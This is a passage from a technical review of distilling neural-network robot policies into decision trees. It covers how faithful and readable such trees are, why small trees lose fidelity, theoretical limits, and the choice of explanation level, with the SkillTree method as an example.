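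They scored each policy on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the teacher, and averaged the middle half of the scores. The averages were roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for classic control, at most about a third for the simulated robots and about a fifth or less for Atari. These averages combine all the model types and sizes, so the best small models did better. Some fairly simple policies solved the half-cheetah, although the threshold was only 3,000. Others solved *Pong*, which has 20 inputs when a program supplies the objects' positions. No model reached the threshold in *Seaquest*, which has 180 inputs and 18 possible actions.

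Kohler and colleagues trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict how simple a policy would be from facts about its task. They measured simplicity by the time a computer needs to work out one action and by the policy's size in bytes. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the total importance in predicting computing time and 36% in predicting size. The margin by which the teacher's return exceeded the threshold, a rough sign of how easy the task is, accounted for 17% of the importance in predicting size.

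The 81% figure probably overstates the effect on axis-aligned trees. A linear rule or an oblique test has a weight for every input, so it takes longer to compute when there are more inputs, however easy the task is. An axis-aligned test compares one input with a threshold whether there are 4 inputs or 180. The forest also learned from only 16 tasks. None of these models succeeded in *Seaquest*, but a larger tree might. A walking robot with 42 inputs lies between *Pong* and *Seaquest* in number of inputs, but it has to command twelve joints at once.

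### Tasks where a smaller model does as well or better

A smaller policy can perform as well as a larger one, or better. On the lander with on-off engines, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing itself up, pruning a tree sometimes raised its return. Kohler and colleagues found that policies could be simplified up to a point without performing worse on the lander, and that the more complex policies failed to solve *Pong*.

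Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) produced the smallest successful trees in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*. They copied networks into oblique trees with a loop much like DAgger, fitting ten trees in each round and using the best one to collect new states. The table gives the smallest depth at which their trees solved each task. The "numbers" are all the weights, thresholds and actions that training can adjust.

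| Task | Depth, oblique tree | Depth, axis-aligned tree | Numbers in the oblique tree | Numbers in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9,155 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 3 | 5 | 134,656 |
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 9 | 136,710 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | over 10 | 31 | 9,797 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 5 | 7 | 156 | 734,806 |
| Cart-and-pole swing-up | 7 | over 10 | 890 | 534,534 |

A full oblique tree of depth $d$ with $D$ inputs has

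$$(2^d - 1)(D + 1) + 2^d$$

adjustable numbers. The lander has 8 inputs, so a tree of depth 2 has three tests with 8 weights and a threshold each, plus four leaves, which makes $3 \times 9 + 4 = 31$.

The oblique trees also matched or beat their teachers on six of the seven tasks at a depth of six or less. Engelhardt and colleagues explain this by plotting which action each policy takes in every state of the mountain car. The network's map contains odd patches in regions that the car never enters. A tree with one or two levels can't reproduce these patches, and its simpler map sometimes works slightly better.

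The mountain car also shows that a copy can be much larger than the task needs. One oblique test or three levels of axis-aligned tests are enough to drive the car out of the valley, but Ringer and Tokic's tree grew to 340 leaves before it stopped by itself. The extra leaves probably record details of the teacher's behaviour that don't affect the return.

A limit on depth and a limit on leaves can give quite different results even when the maximum number of leaves is the same. On the lander, Engelhardt and colleagues found no axis-aligned tree with up to ten levels, and so up to 1,024 leaves, that reached the threshold of 200. Ringer and Tokic's tree, with the same maximum number of leaves, earned 233. Ringer and Tokic copied a different network, and because they didn't limit the depth, CART could put many tests in the regions that needed them.

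Engelhardt and colleagues' tasks all use a single action or motor command at each step, so their results don't show that small oblique trees can control a walking robot. Other methods of fitting oblique trees may also work less well. On the lander, Kohler and colleagues got the best balance of simplicity and return from a small neural network, not a tree.

### Following one path and grasping the whole tree

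The two kinds of simulatability, for a single decision and for the whole policy, come from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton requires that a person be able to do the calculations in reasonable time.

A tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests. If it is perfectly balanced, each decision uses ten of them, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If a person needs five seconds per test, she can work out one action in 50 seconds, but reading all the tests takes about 85 minutes, and by the end she will have forgotten most of them. The tree may therefore be usable for explaining one action, but not for inspecting the whole policy.

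Limiting the number of leaves doesn't guarantee short paths, because the trees that CART grows usually aren't balanced. In the extreme case, each test separates off a single leaf, so a tree with 1,024 leaves has a path of 1,023 tests. Limiting depth does guarantee short paths, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a depth limit to keep its decision trees simulatable. But the whole tree is readable only if the limit is low, since four levels allow at most 16 leaves and ten levels allow up to 1,024.

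A robot's behaviour also consists of many decisions. At fifty steps a second, a two-second stumble involves 100 decisions, or 1,000 tests in the balanced tree. The reader can skip some of these tests because consecutive states often reach the same leaf. Kohler and colleagues raise the same issue. They also added up the computing time over whole episodes, but this didn't change which policies best balanced simplicity and return.

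Their two measures correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability, with computing time standing for the work behind one action and bytes for the size of the whole policy. To make the comparison fair, they first wrote every policy out as plain Python code, one operation after another. Trees took less time to compute than neural networks, but some networks took up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. This fits Lipton's claim that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. However, computing time probably makes models with many multiplications look easier to read than they are, because a processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, while a person finds multiplying them harder.

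Lipton doesn't say how much time is reasonable, but he thinks the limits of human cognition narrow it to a range of several orders of magnitude. For a tree, that could mean anything from ten leaves to ten thousand.

### Tests that a path doesn't need

The path to a leaf can contain tests that don't affect the result. In the first section's balancing tree, one path leads to a push to the right when the pole leans no more than 2° either way and is swinging right. But the tree would also push right if the pole leaned more than 2° to the right, so it is enough that the pole is swinging right and doesn't lean more than 2° to the left. The first test on the path is redundant for this decision, although the tree needs it for others.

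Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that some rules make long redundant paths unavoidable. Suppose a robot must stop if any of ten sensors detects an obstacle. The tree tests the sensors one at a time and stops the robot at the first detection. Whatever the order, one path has nine negative results before the tenth sensor detects an obstacle. That path contains ten tests, although the last result alone explains the stop.

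Izza and colleagues then examined trees that two programs had learned from public datasets. They call a path redundant if it tests at least one input that could be left out because the others already fix the result. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant with one program and 46.9% with the other. (The paper prints identical detailed results for the two programs, so readers can't check the higher figure.) Even in published trees that an algorithm had made as small as possible, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. In one of these trees, a path tested five inputs when two were enough to fix the result. In a much deeper tree, a path had 40 tests, although five or six inputs were enough.

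These datasets are tables of patients, loans and similar cases, so the shares may differ for robots. Izza and colleagues also count unnecessary inputs instead of unnecessary tests. They would not count the balancing tree's path as redundant, because the lean still matters, so the share of unnecessary tests may be higher than their figures suggest.

A program can remove the redundant inputs from a path. It goes through the inputs one at a time, allows each to have any value, and checks whether the tree could then reach a leaf with a different action. If not, the program leaves that input out of the explanation; otherwise it puts it back. This took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for trees from one learning program and 0.29 seconds for trees from the other. The result can depend on the order in which the program tries the inputs. One path with ten tests had 39 different minimal explanations.

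Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems too harsh for single decisions, since a program can shorten the paths through the tree in well under a second. But the criticism does apply when engineers give people the raw path. Shortening the paths also doesn't help an inspector who has to read the whole tree, because the tree stays the same size.

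### Why an oblique test is harder to read

Oblique trees can be so small because one sloping boundary can replace a long staircase of right-angled steps. Engelhardt and colleagues' tree for the cart and pole has only one test:

$$4.904x - 0.1829v + 19.1497\,\theta + 1.5203\,\omega \le -0.0003.$$

Here $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle in radians and its angular velocity. Suppose the cart and pole are still and the pole leans 0.02 radians, or about 1°, to the left. With the cart at the centre of the track, the sum is −0.38 and the answer is yes. With the cart 0.1 units to the right of the centre, the sum is 0.11 and the answer is no. The same lean can therefore lead to pushes in opposite directions. A person can calculate this in a minute with a pocket calculator but will find it hard to say what the test checks for. Engelhardt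 and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the sum, which adds different physical quantities and so has no direct physical meaning.

Lipton calls a model *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation by itself. A test such as "does the pole lean more than 2° to the right?" meets this condition. A weight in a sum often doesn't, because its value depends on which other inputs are in the model. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

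One way Engelhardt and colleagues suggest to help the reader is to vary a single weight, from the negative of its value to double its value, and measure the return each time. For the cart and pole, this showed that the lean was the most important input and that the cart's velocity could be dropped, leaving three terms. For the lander, they could drop the two ground-contact inputs with little effect. They also found that in many tests, the input with the largest weight wasn't the one that affected the return most. This counts against Silva and colleagues' method of hardening trees, which keeps only the input with the largest weight.

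The other aid is to plot how far the robot's state is from the test's boundary over time. In a pendulum task, the state quickly moved to the boundary of the first test and stayed there. For small leans, that boundary is $\omega = -5.3\sin\theta$, where the minus sign means that the pole is swinging back towards upright. A rod of length $\ell$ comes to rest exactly upright if its speed is

$$|\omega| = \sqrt{\frac{3g}{\ell}(1 - \cos\theta)}.$$

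At a lean of 0.3 radians, with the simulator's values $g = 10$ and $\ell = 1$, this gives 1.2 radians per second, and the tree's boundary gives 1.6. (Engelhardt and colleagues' formula gives 0.8 because it omits a factor of two.) The test therefore keeps the pole at roughly the speed that will bring it to rest upright. This is a much better explanation than the weighted sum, but finding it took a physicist's calculation as well as the tree.

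### Leaf counts are stand-ins for human understanding

Ringer and Tokic counted leaves, Kohler and colleagues measured computing time and bytes, and Engelhardt and colleagues counted levels and parameters. None of them tested readers, so the numbers in this section don't measure how well people understood a tree. Kohler and colleagues do check that their measures agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. That check supports a ranking of model types, but it doesn't show how many leaves a tree can have before people can no longer follow it.

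Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of readability, since a larger tree with clear inputs can be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure inputs. People's opinions may be a poor measure too, since users' ratings of explanations in the experiments of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) didn't predict how well the explanations helped them anticipate a model's output. Language models are a cheaper substitute for human readers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can answer without using the explanation.

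Until an engineer can test her tree on its intended readers, she should report more than the number of leaves. She can add the number of different inputs, the longest path, and the average number of tests per decision, weighted by how often the robot reaches each leaf. This average can be misleading. If a walking robot spends 90% of its steps in leaves three tests deep and 10% in leaves twelve deep, the average is 3.9 tests. But the stumble she has to explain probably happens in the 10%, so she should also report the length of the paths the robot takes just before it falls.

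## Why small trees lose fidelity

Adding leaves to a tree can bring it closer to the network it copies if its boxes fit the network's decision boundary badly, but no number of leaves helps if the tree lacks some of the information the network uses. An engineer therefore needs to know why the tree and the network disagree, and she can often tell from where the disagreements occur.

### Slanted boundaries

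Suppose a network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1, and pushes right when $y > x$ and left otherwise. The boundary between the two actions is the diagonal of a square, which an axis-aligned tree can only approximate with steps. One way is to cut the square into $k$ vertical strips of equal width, and to split each strip at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. Each strip then has two leaves. In each strip the tree is wrong on two small triangles, one above the diagonal and one below, whose legs have length $1/(2k)$. The total error is

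$$2k \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2k}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4k}.$$

This construction needs 25 strips, and so 50 leaves, to reduce the error to 1% of the area. Halving the error doubles both numbers. The single oblique test $y - x > 0$ has no error.

The 1% figure is based on a robot that visits every part of the square equally often. A balancing controller tends to keep the robot close to the boundary, as in Engelhardt and colleagues' pendulum task. If all the states lie very close to the diagonal, on both sides of it, each leaf contains about as many right pushes as left pushes, and the same 50-leaf tree is wrong about half the time.

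A tree with this problem repeatedly tests the same two inputs with gradually changing thresholds. The disagreements form a narrow band along a line when the engineer plots them against those inputs.

The engineer can then switch to oblique tests, or give the tree the weighted sum as an extra input. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their pole-balancing tree an extra input called "pole urgency", $\theta + K_d\,\omega$, where $\theta$ is the lean, $\omega$ is the swing and $K_d$ is a constant. Each test still compared one input with a threshold, but the tree's boundaries now ran diagonally across a plot of lean against swing. This sum is easier to interpret than most because $K_d$ is a length of time, so the sum is roughly the lean that the pole will have after that time if it keeps swinging at the same speed. However, the engineer has to know in advance which inputs to combine. Al-Tamari and Kadour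 took their combination from classical control theory, which won't always provide one.

### Many inputs

Take a network with $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose command is simply their average. A tree with a constant in each leaf has to stay within $e$ of that command everywhere. The following argument gives a minimum number of leaves:

1. Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree is a box. Let its sides have lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_d$.
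2. Inside the box, the average of the inputs is lowest at one corner and highest at the opposite one. The difference is $(\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_d)/d$, the mean side length.
3. The leaf outputs one number, which has to be within $e$ of both extremes. The mean side length is therefore at most $2e$.
4. The volume of the box is the product of its sides. For a given mean, this product is largest when all the sides are equal, so the volume is at most $(2e)^d$.
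5. Together the leaves fill a cube of volume 1, so there are at least $(1/(2e))^d$ of them.

With $e = 0.05$, the tree needs at least 100 leaves for two inputs and $10^{17}$ for the half-cheetah's seventeen. A linear formula represents the same function exactly with seventeen equal weights.

This is a worst case, because the tree has to be accurate in every corner of the cube. If the inputs are independent and all values are equally likely, averages near 0 or 1 are very rare. A single leaf that always outputs 0.5 then has a root-mean-square error of only $1/\sqrt{12 \times 17} \approx 0.07$. But it is expensive to improve on that single leaf. For a given volume, the command varies least inside a box with equal sides, and it follows that a tree with $L$ leaves has a root-mean-square error of at least

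$$\frac{L^{-1/d}}{\sqrt{12d}}.$$

For seventeen inputs, 1,024 leaves reduce the error from 0.07 to 0.047 at best, and halving it takes $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ leaves.

*A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (Tan, Agarwal and Yu, 2021) proves a related result for trees that learn from noisy examples. The target is a sum of separate functions, one for each of the $s$ inputs that matter, and each leaf outputs the average of the examples in it. With $n$ examples, the expected squared error can't shrink faster than $n^{-2/(s+2)}$. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many examples if ten inputs matter, and 2,048 times as many if twenty do. In simulations with 50 inputs, of which ten or twenty mattered, a version of CART that used separate data to choose the tests and to compute the averages came close to these rates.

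The bound holds even if someone who already knows the target function chooses the boxes, so a better search for tests wouldn't help. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, because each leaf's average leaves out any information about the overall pattern from examples in other leaves. Random forests improved faster in the simulations, but a forest can't be read as a single tree. Copying a network without randomness is easier in one respect, because the examples contain no noise, but the tree still needs a minimum number of leaves.

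Trees copied from actual policies are much smaller than the worst case, but still too large to read in full. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes several communicating agents, each with its own tree of 50 inputs. Each tree has about 1,801 leaves at a depth of 15 and about 4,201 at a depth of 20. It was fitted to 100,000 recorded decisions, so it could not have more leaves than that. The 1,024-leaf trees of Ringer and Tokic earned only about half of the network's return on the half-cheetah and the two-legged walker, perhaps because they had too few leaves for the number of inputs.

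The engineer can check for this cause by plotting agreement against the number of leaves. If many inputs each add a little to the command, agreement keeps rising slowly as leaves are added. A linear rule may then match the network better than a tree with hundreds of leaves.

### Inputs that matter only in combination

Linear rules don't solve every problem with several inputs. For example, a robot with two driven wheels may have to steer around obstacles. If an obstacle is on its left, it should rotate clockwise when driving forwards and anticlockwise when reversing. If the obstacle is on its right, the two rotations are swapped. When all four situations are equally common, knowing only the obstacle's side or only the driving direction doesn't help predict the rotation. Testing either input alone leaves the Gini impurity at 0.5, so CART has no basis for choosing that test. A single oblique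 test can't separate the two actions either.

Parity is the extreme case. Suppose a policy has $n$ yes-or-no inputs and goes right if the number of yeses is odd and left if it is even. Changing any one input changes the action. If a path through the tree leaves out even one input, its leaf covers as many left cases as right cases and is correct in only half of them. A tree that always matches the policy therefore has to test all $n$ inputs on every path, which takes $2^n$ leaves, or 1,024 for ten inputs. A program can compute the same policy in a line or two by counting the yeses and checking whether the total is odd.

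Pure parity is unlikely in a robot, but small combinations like the steering example are fairly common. The engineer may notice that the first few levels hardly improve on a one-leaf tree, and that agreement rises sharply once a path includes all the inputs in the combination. She can again fix this by adding a better input. If it gives the obstacle's side relative to the direction of travel, the tree needs only one test.

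### The thin part of the state space

A small tree may still be faithful where it matters, because a robot never visits most of the cube. In a steady trot, the joint angles and velocities repeat with every stride, so the states lie near a closed loop, and a few dozen leaves along it may be enough.

Some theory supports this. In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) study the states that a robot reaches shortly after a given state, under the policies that training produces. They prove that these states concentrate around a surface with at most $2m + 1$ dimensions, where $m$ is the number of motor commands, regardless of the number of inputs. The proof assumes smooth physics without random disturbances, and extremely wide networks with a single hidden layer. They also estimated the dimension from recorded states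 of four simulated robots, and found that it was below the limit for all four and far below the number of inputs.

The limit is too high for a small tree to achieve high fidelity. The half-cheetah has six motor commands, so the limit is 13 dimensions, compared with 17 inputs. If the number of leaves grew with the dimension as in the averaging example, the tree would need about $10^{13}$ leaves instead of $10^{17}$. The defender's reply works only if the actual dimension is much lower than 13, as it is in a steady gait.

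It also works only while the robot stays on its usual path. If all seventeen inputs in the averaging example rise and fall together, a tree with ten leaves can test just one of them and stay within 0.05 of the average. Suppose someone then pushes the robot, and the tested input stays at 0.85 while the other sixteen drop to 0.1. The true average is now 0.14, but the tree still outputs 0.85. Its error is 0.71, about fourteen times the largest error it makes on the usual path.

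The policy keeps the robot on the thin surface, but a push can take it off. Tiwari and colleagues demonstrate the policy's confining effect in a simple system with one command and between three and ten state variables. A suitable sequence of commands can drive this system to any state, but when they ran a thousand randomly chosen neural policies on it, the states the policies reached had an estimated dimension of no more than three. The other states remain physically possible, and a tree trained on undisturbed runs has no data about them.

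The engineer can recognise this problem if agreement is high on held-out ordinary episodes and much lower on disturbed ones. Adding leaves fitted to the same undisturbed episodes won't help, so she has to add disturbed episodes to the training data. The tree will then probably need more leaves to cover the wider range of states.

### Constant leaves and chattering motors

A network's motor command usually changes smoothly with its inputs, while most trees have one fixed command in each leaf. Suppose a network pushes with 1 newton for every degree that a pole leans. A tree with two leaves might push right with 2 newtons whenever the pole leans right, and left with 2 newtons whenever it leans left. The tree has no leaf that applies zero force, so it pushes the pole past upright, then pushes it back, and the pole never comes to rest. Control engineers call this use of two fixed commands bang-bang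 control, and the rapid switching of the motor chattering.

In Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole simulation, the effect appeared in a tree that looked like a good copy of the network. The network could choose any command from −3 to 3. A plot of the tree's commands against the network's for the same states showed horizontal bands, one for each value stored in the leaves, close to the line of perfect agreement. For any single state, the tree's command was a rounded version of the network's. The jerky pushes and the rocking appeared only once the tree controlled the pole, which then spent most of its time near two angles, one on each side of upright.

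Al-Tamari and Kadour don't report how often the tree switched, so readers can't easily judge how quickly the switching would wear out a motor. They also describe the bounded rocking as mathematical proof that the tree is stable, but fifty simulated episodes can only make stability plausible.

More leaves make the jumps between commands smaller, but a tree of depth 7, like Al-Tamari and Kadour's, can already have up to 128 leaves. CART places them where they reduce the squared error most, which may not be near upright, where fine control matters. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest passing the output through a low-pass filter, which smooths out fast changes. This would protect the motor, but the robot would no longer carry out the command in the leaf, so a reader would also need to know the recent commands to work out what the robot does.

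Linear formulas in the leaves remove only some of the jumps. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) divides the possible states into regions, each containing the states nearest to one reference point, and fits a linear rule in each region. It used 32 regions for a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The force on the car varies within a region but can still jump at the borders, and it switched from left to right more abruptly than with the original network.

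If the tree is only a surrogate, the motors don't chatter, but someone reading the tree may think the network switches abruptly at a threshold when its output actually changes gradually. Anyone who uses the tree to predict the robot's movement will also predict rocking that doesn't happen.

### Policies with a memory

A mobile robot drives down a corridor and passes a sign that points left or right. Five seconds later it reaches a junction that looks the same whichever way the sign pointed. A network with memory turns the way the sign pointed. A tree that receives only the current observation sends both cases to the same leaf, so it always turns the same way. If the two signs are equally common, the tree is wrong at half of the junctions, however many leaves it has.

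The highest agreement that any such tree can reach is

$$F_{\max} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a P(a \mid o),$$

where $P(o)$ is the share of steps with observation $o$, and $P(a \mid o)$ is the share of those steps in which the network takes action $a$. If the junction accounts for 2% of all steps and the network's action is predictable everywhere else, the limit is $0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99$. An overall score of 99% can therefore hide a tree that gets every second turn wrong.

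Past information causes this problem when the network stores it but the tree doesn't get it. The walking policy in the first section avoids the problem because its twelve previous commands are among its 42 inputs, which the tree also receives. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspected that stored information was the cause when their tree indicated that a boat was still travelling after it had begun its survey. Action chunks have a similar effect. The vision-language-action model on Chen and colleagues' humanoid plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, so a command near the end of a chunk depends on a picture taken more than a second earlier.

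A tree can lose fidelity because the network's commands depend on earlier observations that the tree doesn't receive. Pairs of logged steps with almost identical inputs and very different commands can be a sign of this. An engineer can confirm it by giving the network two different histories that end in the same observation. If the network's commands differ, no tree that receives only that observation can copy both.

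If she knows what the network remembers, one extra input such as "the last sign pointed left" solves the problem. If she doesn't, she can give the tree a longer history, but one second of the walking policy's inputs at fifty steps a second is already 2,100 numbers. (Hidden information also makes it harder to train a tree directly, as Kohler and colleagues found.)

Even a policy without memory can need an explanation that covers more than one step. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), a study of the half-cheetah, argues that the relation between inputs and outputs at a single moment isn't enough to explain a continuous movement such as running. A tree may copy every command correctly without showing which phase of the stride the robot is in.

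### Inputs without names

A small camera image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A tree could test whether the red value in row 80, column 112 is above 0.43. Even if the tree matched the network perfectly, this test would explain nothing, because the same pixel can show a kerb at one moment and a shoe at the next. If the camera tilts by a degree, the kerb moves to other pixels.

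The large robot models of 2026, such as Ai and colleagues' π0.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, work mainly with camera images and text. Joint readings are their only inputs for which a threshold is meaningful to a reader. Testing whether a word is present ignores word order, so such tests can't distinguish "put the cup on the plate" from "put the plate on the cup", which require different movements.

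Replacing the pixels with numbers that a network has extracted from them, as Qian and colleagues did, doesn't help if the reader then has to interpret "feature 12". By contrast, the most frequent tests in the trees from *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* concern the distance to the nearest target (18% of all tests), the agent's communication degree (12%) and the distance to the boundary (9%). The 1,801 leaves are too many to remember, but most readers can understand a test on the distance to a target.

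A tree of meaningless tests can still agree with the network almost everywhere, so a fidelity score can't reveal this problem. The engineer can check for it by asking someone to say in words what a test checks for, or by shifting the picture by one pixel. If the tree then follows a different path while the network's command stays the same, the tests don't correspond to anything in the scene. The usual remedy is to use named features and skills, which changes the level at which the tree explains the robot.

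### When a sufficiently accurate tree exists

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study which yes-or-no decisions a shallow tree can copy. They fix the kind of test the tree may use, consider every possible distribution of states, and prove that exactly one of three cases holds. They illustrate the cases with a policy that outputs yes inside a circle of radius 1 and no outside it.

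- **Trees can't get arbitrarily close to the policy.** This happens if the tests use only the horizontal position. A point inside the disc and a point directly above the disc then look the same. If half of all states are at each point, every tree is wrong half the time.
- **Trees can get as close as desired, but the accuracy doesn't determine how deep they must be.** This happens if a test can use any straight line. Polygons with more and more sides approach the circle. But the more closely the states crowd around the circle, the more sides the tree needs for the same accuracy.
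- **A fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.** This happens if no states occur in a narrow ring just outside the circle. A polygon that fits inside the ring separates all the yeses from all the noes. If the ring is a tenth as wide as the radius, eight sides are enough, and if it is a hundredth as wide, 23 are.

The staircase along the diagonal is an example of the second case, since a staircase with any fixed number of steps still gets some states close to the diagonal wrong.

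For simple kinds of test, including axis-aligned and oblique ones, Bressan and colleagues show that if the required accuracy sets any limit on the depth a tree needs, then one constant depth is enough for every accuracy. Surprisingly, this rules out intermediate cases, where trees would need to get gradually deeper as the required accuracy rises. The proof starts from trees of some depth $d$ that are only slightly better than guessing. A majority vote among a fixed number $r$ of these trees gives the right answer. To turn the vote into a single tree, one attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, which gives a depth of at most $r \times d$.

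That constant can be large. Combining 25 trees of depth 3 can produce a tree with 75 levels. Limited sensor resolution makes the third case even less informative. A 12-bit sensor has 4,096 possible readings, so twelve tests can identify any one of them. With two such sensors, a tree of 24 levels can copy any yes-or-no policy exactly. Every such policy therefore belongs to the third case, although its tree may need 16.8 million leaves.

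The second case doesn't rule out a good small tree either. It means the tree would fail on some distribution of states, but the engineer cares about the states her robot visits. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no outputs, not continuous motor commands, and it shows a tree exists without giving a practical way to find it.

### The complexity gap

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses a measure of complexity that applies to any kind of explanation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that an explanation must give a different output from the network for at least one input if its Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the network's by more than a certain constant. This is because if the two agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the network's function,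 and the network's Kolmogorov complexity would be no higher than the explanation's.

The theorem counts every possible input, so the one disagreement it guarantees might occur in a posture the robot never takes. The theorem also doesn't show how many other disagreements there are. A network's size doesn't reveal its Kolmogorov complexity, because a network with millions of parameters may compute something quite simple, and no general method can calculate the length of the shortest program. Even a function with a short program may need a large tree, as parity does.

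Rao also states a minimum error for explanations of smooth functions, which would be far more useful to an engineer. It can't be correct as stated, because it also covers constant functions, which a single-leaf tree copies exactly.

Rao shows that, for a given complexity, the best explanation of a small neighbourhood never has a larger maximum error there than the best explanation of all inputs has overall. This is because one can always use the global explanation locally. On the square with the diagonal boundary, the staircase needs 50 leaves to get within 1%, but a single leaf is exact in a patch that the diagonal doesn't cross. The engineer may therefore be able to explain one stumble with a much smaller tree fitted only to nearby states, as long as nobody applies that tree to other stumbles.

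## Choosing the level at which to explain the behaviour

A decision tree may need thousands of leaves to copy a robot's motor commands, but only a handful to copy its choice between "carry" and "put down". An explanation's *level of abstraction* is the vocabulary it uses, from motor commands through named features and skills to goals. Moving to a higher level usually makes the tree smaller and easier to read, but leaves out more of what the robot does. An engineer looking for a fault has to make sure that the level she chooses doesn't leave it out.

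### One cup, four explanations

A household robot carries cups from the sink to the dining table. It lets go of one cup 5 cm short of the table edge, and the cup falls. A cloth hangs from the table over the back of a chair, and the robot's vision software has misclassified the cloth as tabletop. The software therefore places the edge 15 cm too close to the robot and estimates that the cup is 10 cm inside the edge.

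An explanation in terms of motor commands might be that the gripper opened because the wrist was less than 80 cm above the floor and the previous command had already started to open the fingers. A technician can use this to find out whether the gripper opened on command or the cup slipped. But the explanation doesn't include the table, so it can't show that the robot was wrong about where the table was.

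In terms of named features, the explanation for the robot's choice is that the cup was 10 cm inside the table edge and 1 cm above the tabletop. This identifies the facts about the scene that the choice depended on. However, the cup was not inside the edge at all, and an engineer would have no reason to doubt the explanation unless she measured the cup's position. The explanation also leaves out mechanical faults, such as a sticky finger that releases cups late.

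In terms of skills, the robot had finished "carry" and started "put down" because the table was within reach. This explains what the robot was doing and why it switched skills. From this explanation, a reader could notice a robot starting to put cups down while still at the sink, but not a fault within a skill, such as letting go in the wrong place.

One way to explain a robot's behaviour is to state its goal, such as putting the cups on the table for dinner. The family then knows what the robot was trying to do, and could spot a misunderstanding if they had asked for the cups to go in the dishwasher. But the same explanation applies whether a cup lands on the table or on the floor.

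All four explanations accurately describe what the robot did, but none mentions the cloth. The explanation in named features comes closest, because it contains a statement that someone can check and find false.

### A tree that chooses among learned skills

Wen, Li and colleagues, in *SkillTree*, use a decision tree to choose a skill every ten time steps, and a neural network to turn that skill into motor commands. They build the controller in three stages:

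1. They cut recorded demonstrations into segments of ten steps. One network summarises each segment as a list of numbers, and the program replaces this with the closest of 8 or 16 learned lists. Each of these lists represents a skill. A second network learns to reproduce the motor commands from the skill and the robot's current state.
2. They freeze the second network and train a soft tree by reinforcement learning to choose the skills. A penalty discourages choices that are rare in similar states in the demonstrations, so the robot doesn't have to explore at random.
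3. They record the soft tree's choices while it controls the robot, and fit an ordinary tree to them with CART.

Wen and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms with four tasks. In one kitchen task, the arm has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light, in that order. The table gives the average number of subtasks completed:

| Controller | Leaves | Kitchen, first task | Kitchen, second task | Drawer, slider and lights | Office clearing |
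|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that chooses skills | none | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary tree copied from that network | 949–998 | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| SkillTree after stage 2 | 64 | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| SkillTree after stage 3, best version | 64 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

SkillTree did far better than the ordinary tree, despite having about a fifteenth as many leaves. One likely reason is that it makes fewer and simpler decisions. In a 280-step kitchen episode, SkillTree chooses one of 16 skills 28 times, whereas a tree that controls the motors sets nine numbers at every step. Errors in choosing skills therefore have fewer chances to compound.

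For the first kitchen task, even a tree with three levels of tests completed 3.03 subtasks on average. Its seven tests compare the positions of objects and arm joints with thresholds, but the printed tree gives these positions names such as "qpos_obj_10", which a reader has to look up. The skills have only numbers, so to find out what each one does, Wen and colleagues made the robot repeat a single skill and recorded which subtasks it completed. Each skill was good at different subtasks to different degrees, so a label such as "the kettle skill" would be only roughly right.

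The skills themselves stay opaque because a neural network carries them out. If the household robot had this design, the tree could show why the robot chose "put down" but not why it released the cup in the wrong place.

The best version copies the soft tree less faithfully than its score suggests, because Wen and colleagues fitted it only to the soft tree's more successful episodes. On the task with the drawer, slider and lights, it averaged 3.00, compared with 2.42 for a tree fitted to all the episodes and 1.90 for the soft tree. The higher average is an advantage if the final tree chooses the robot's skills, but that tree would be a misleading explanation of the soft tree. The method also needs a set of demonstrations, and Wen and colleagues say it isn't well suited to camera images.

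### Showing what may happen next

A path through an ordinary decision tree doesn't show what the robot will do next, which someone standing nearby may care about more than why it opened its gripper.

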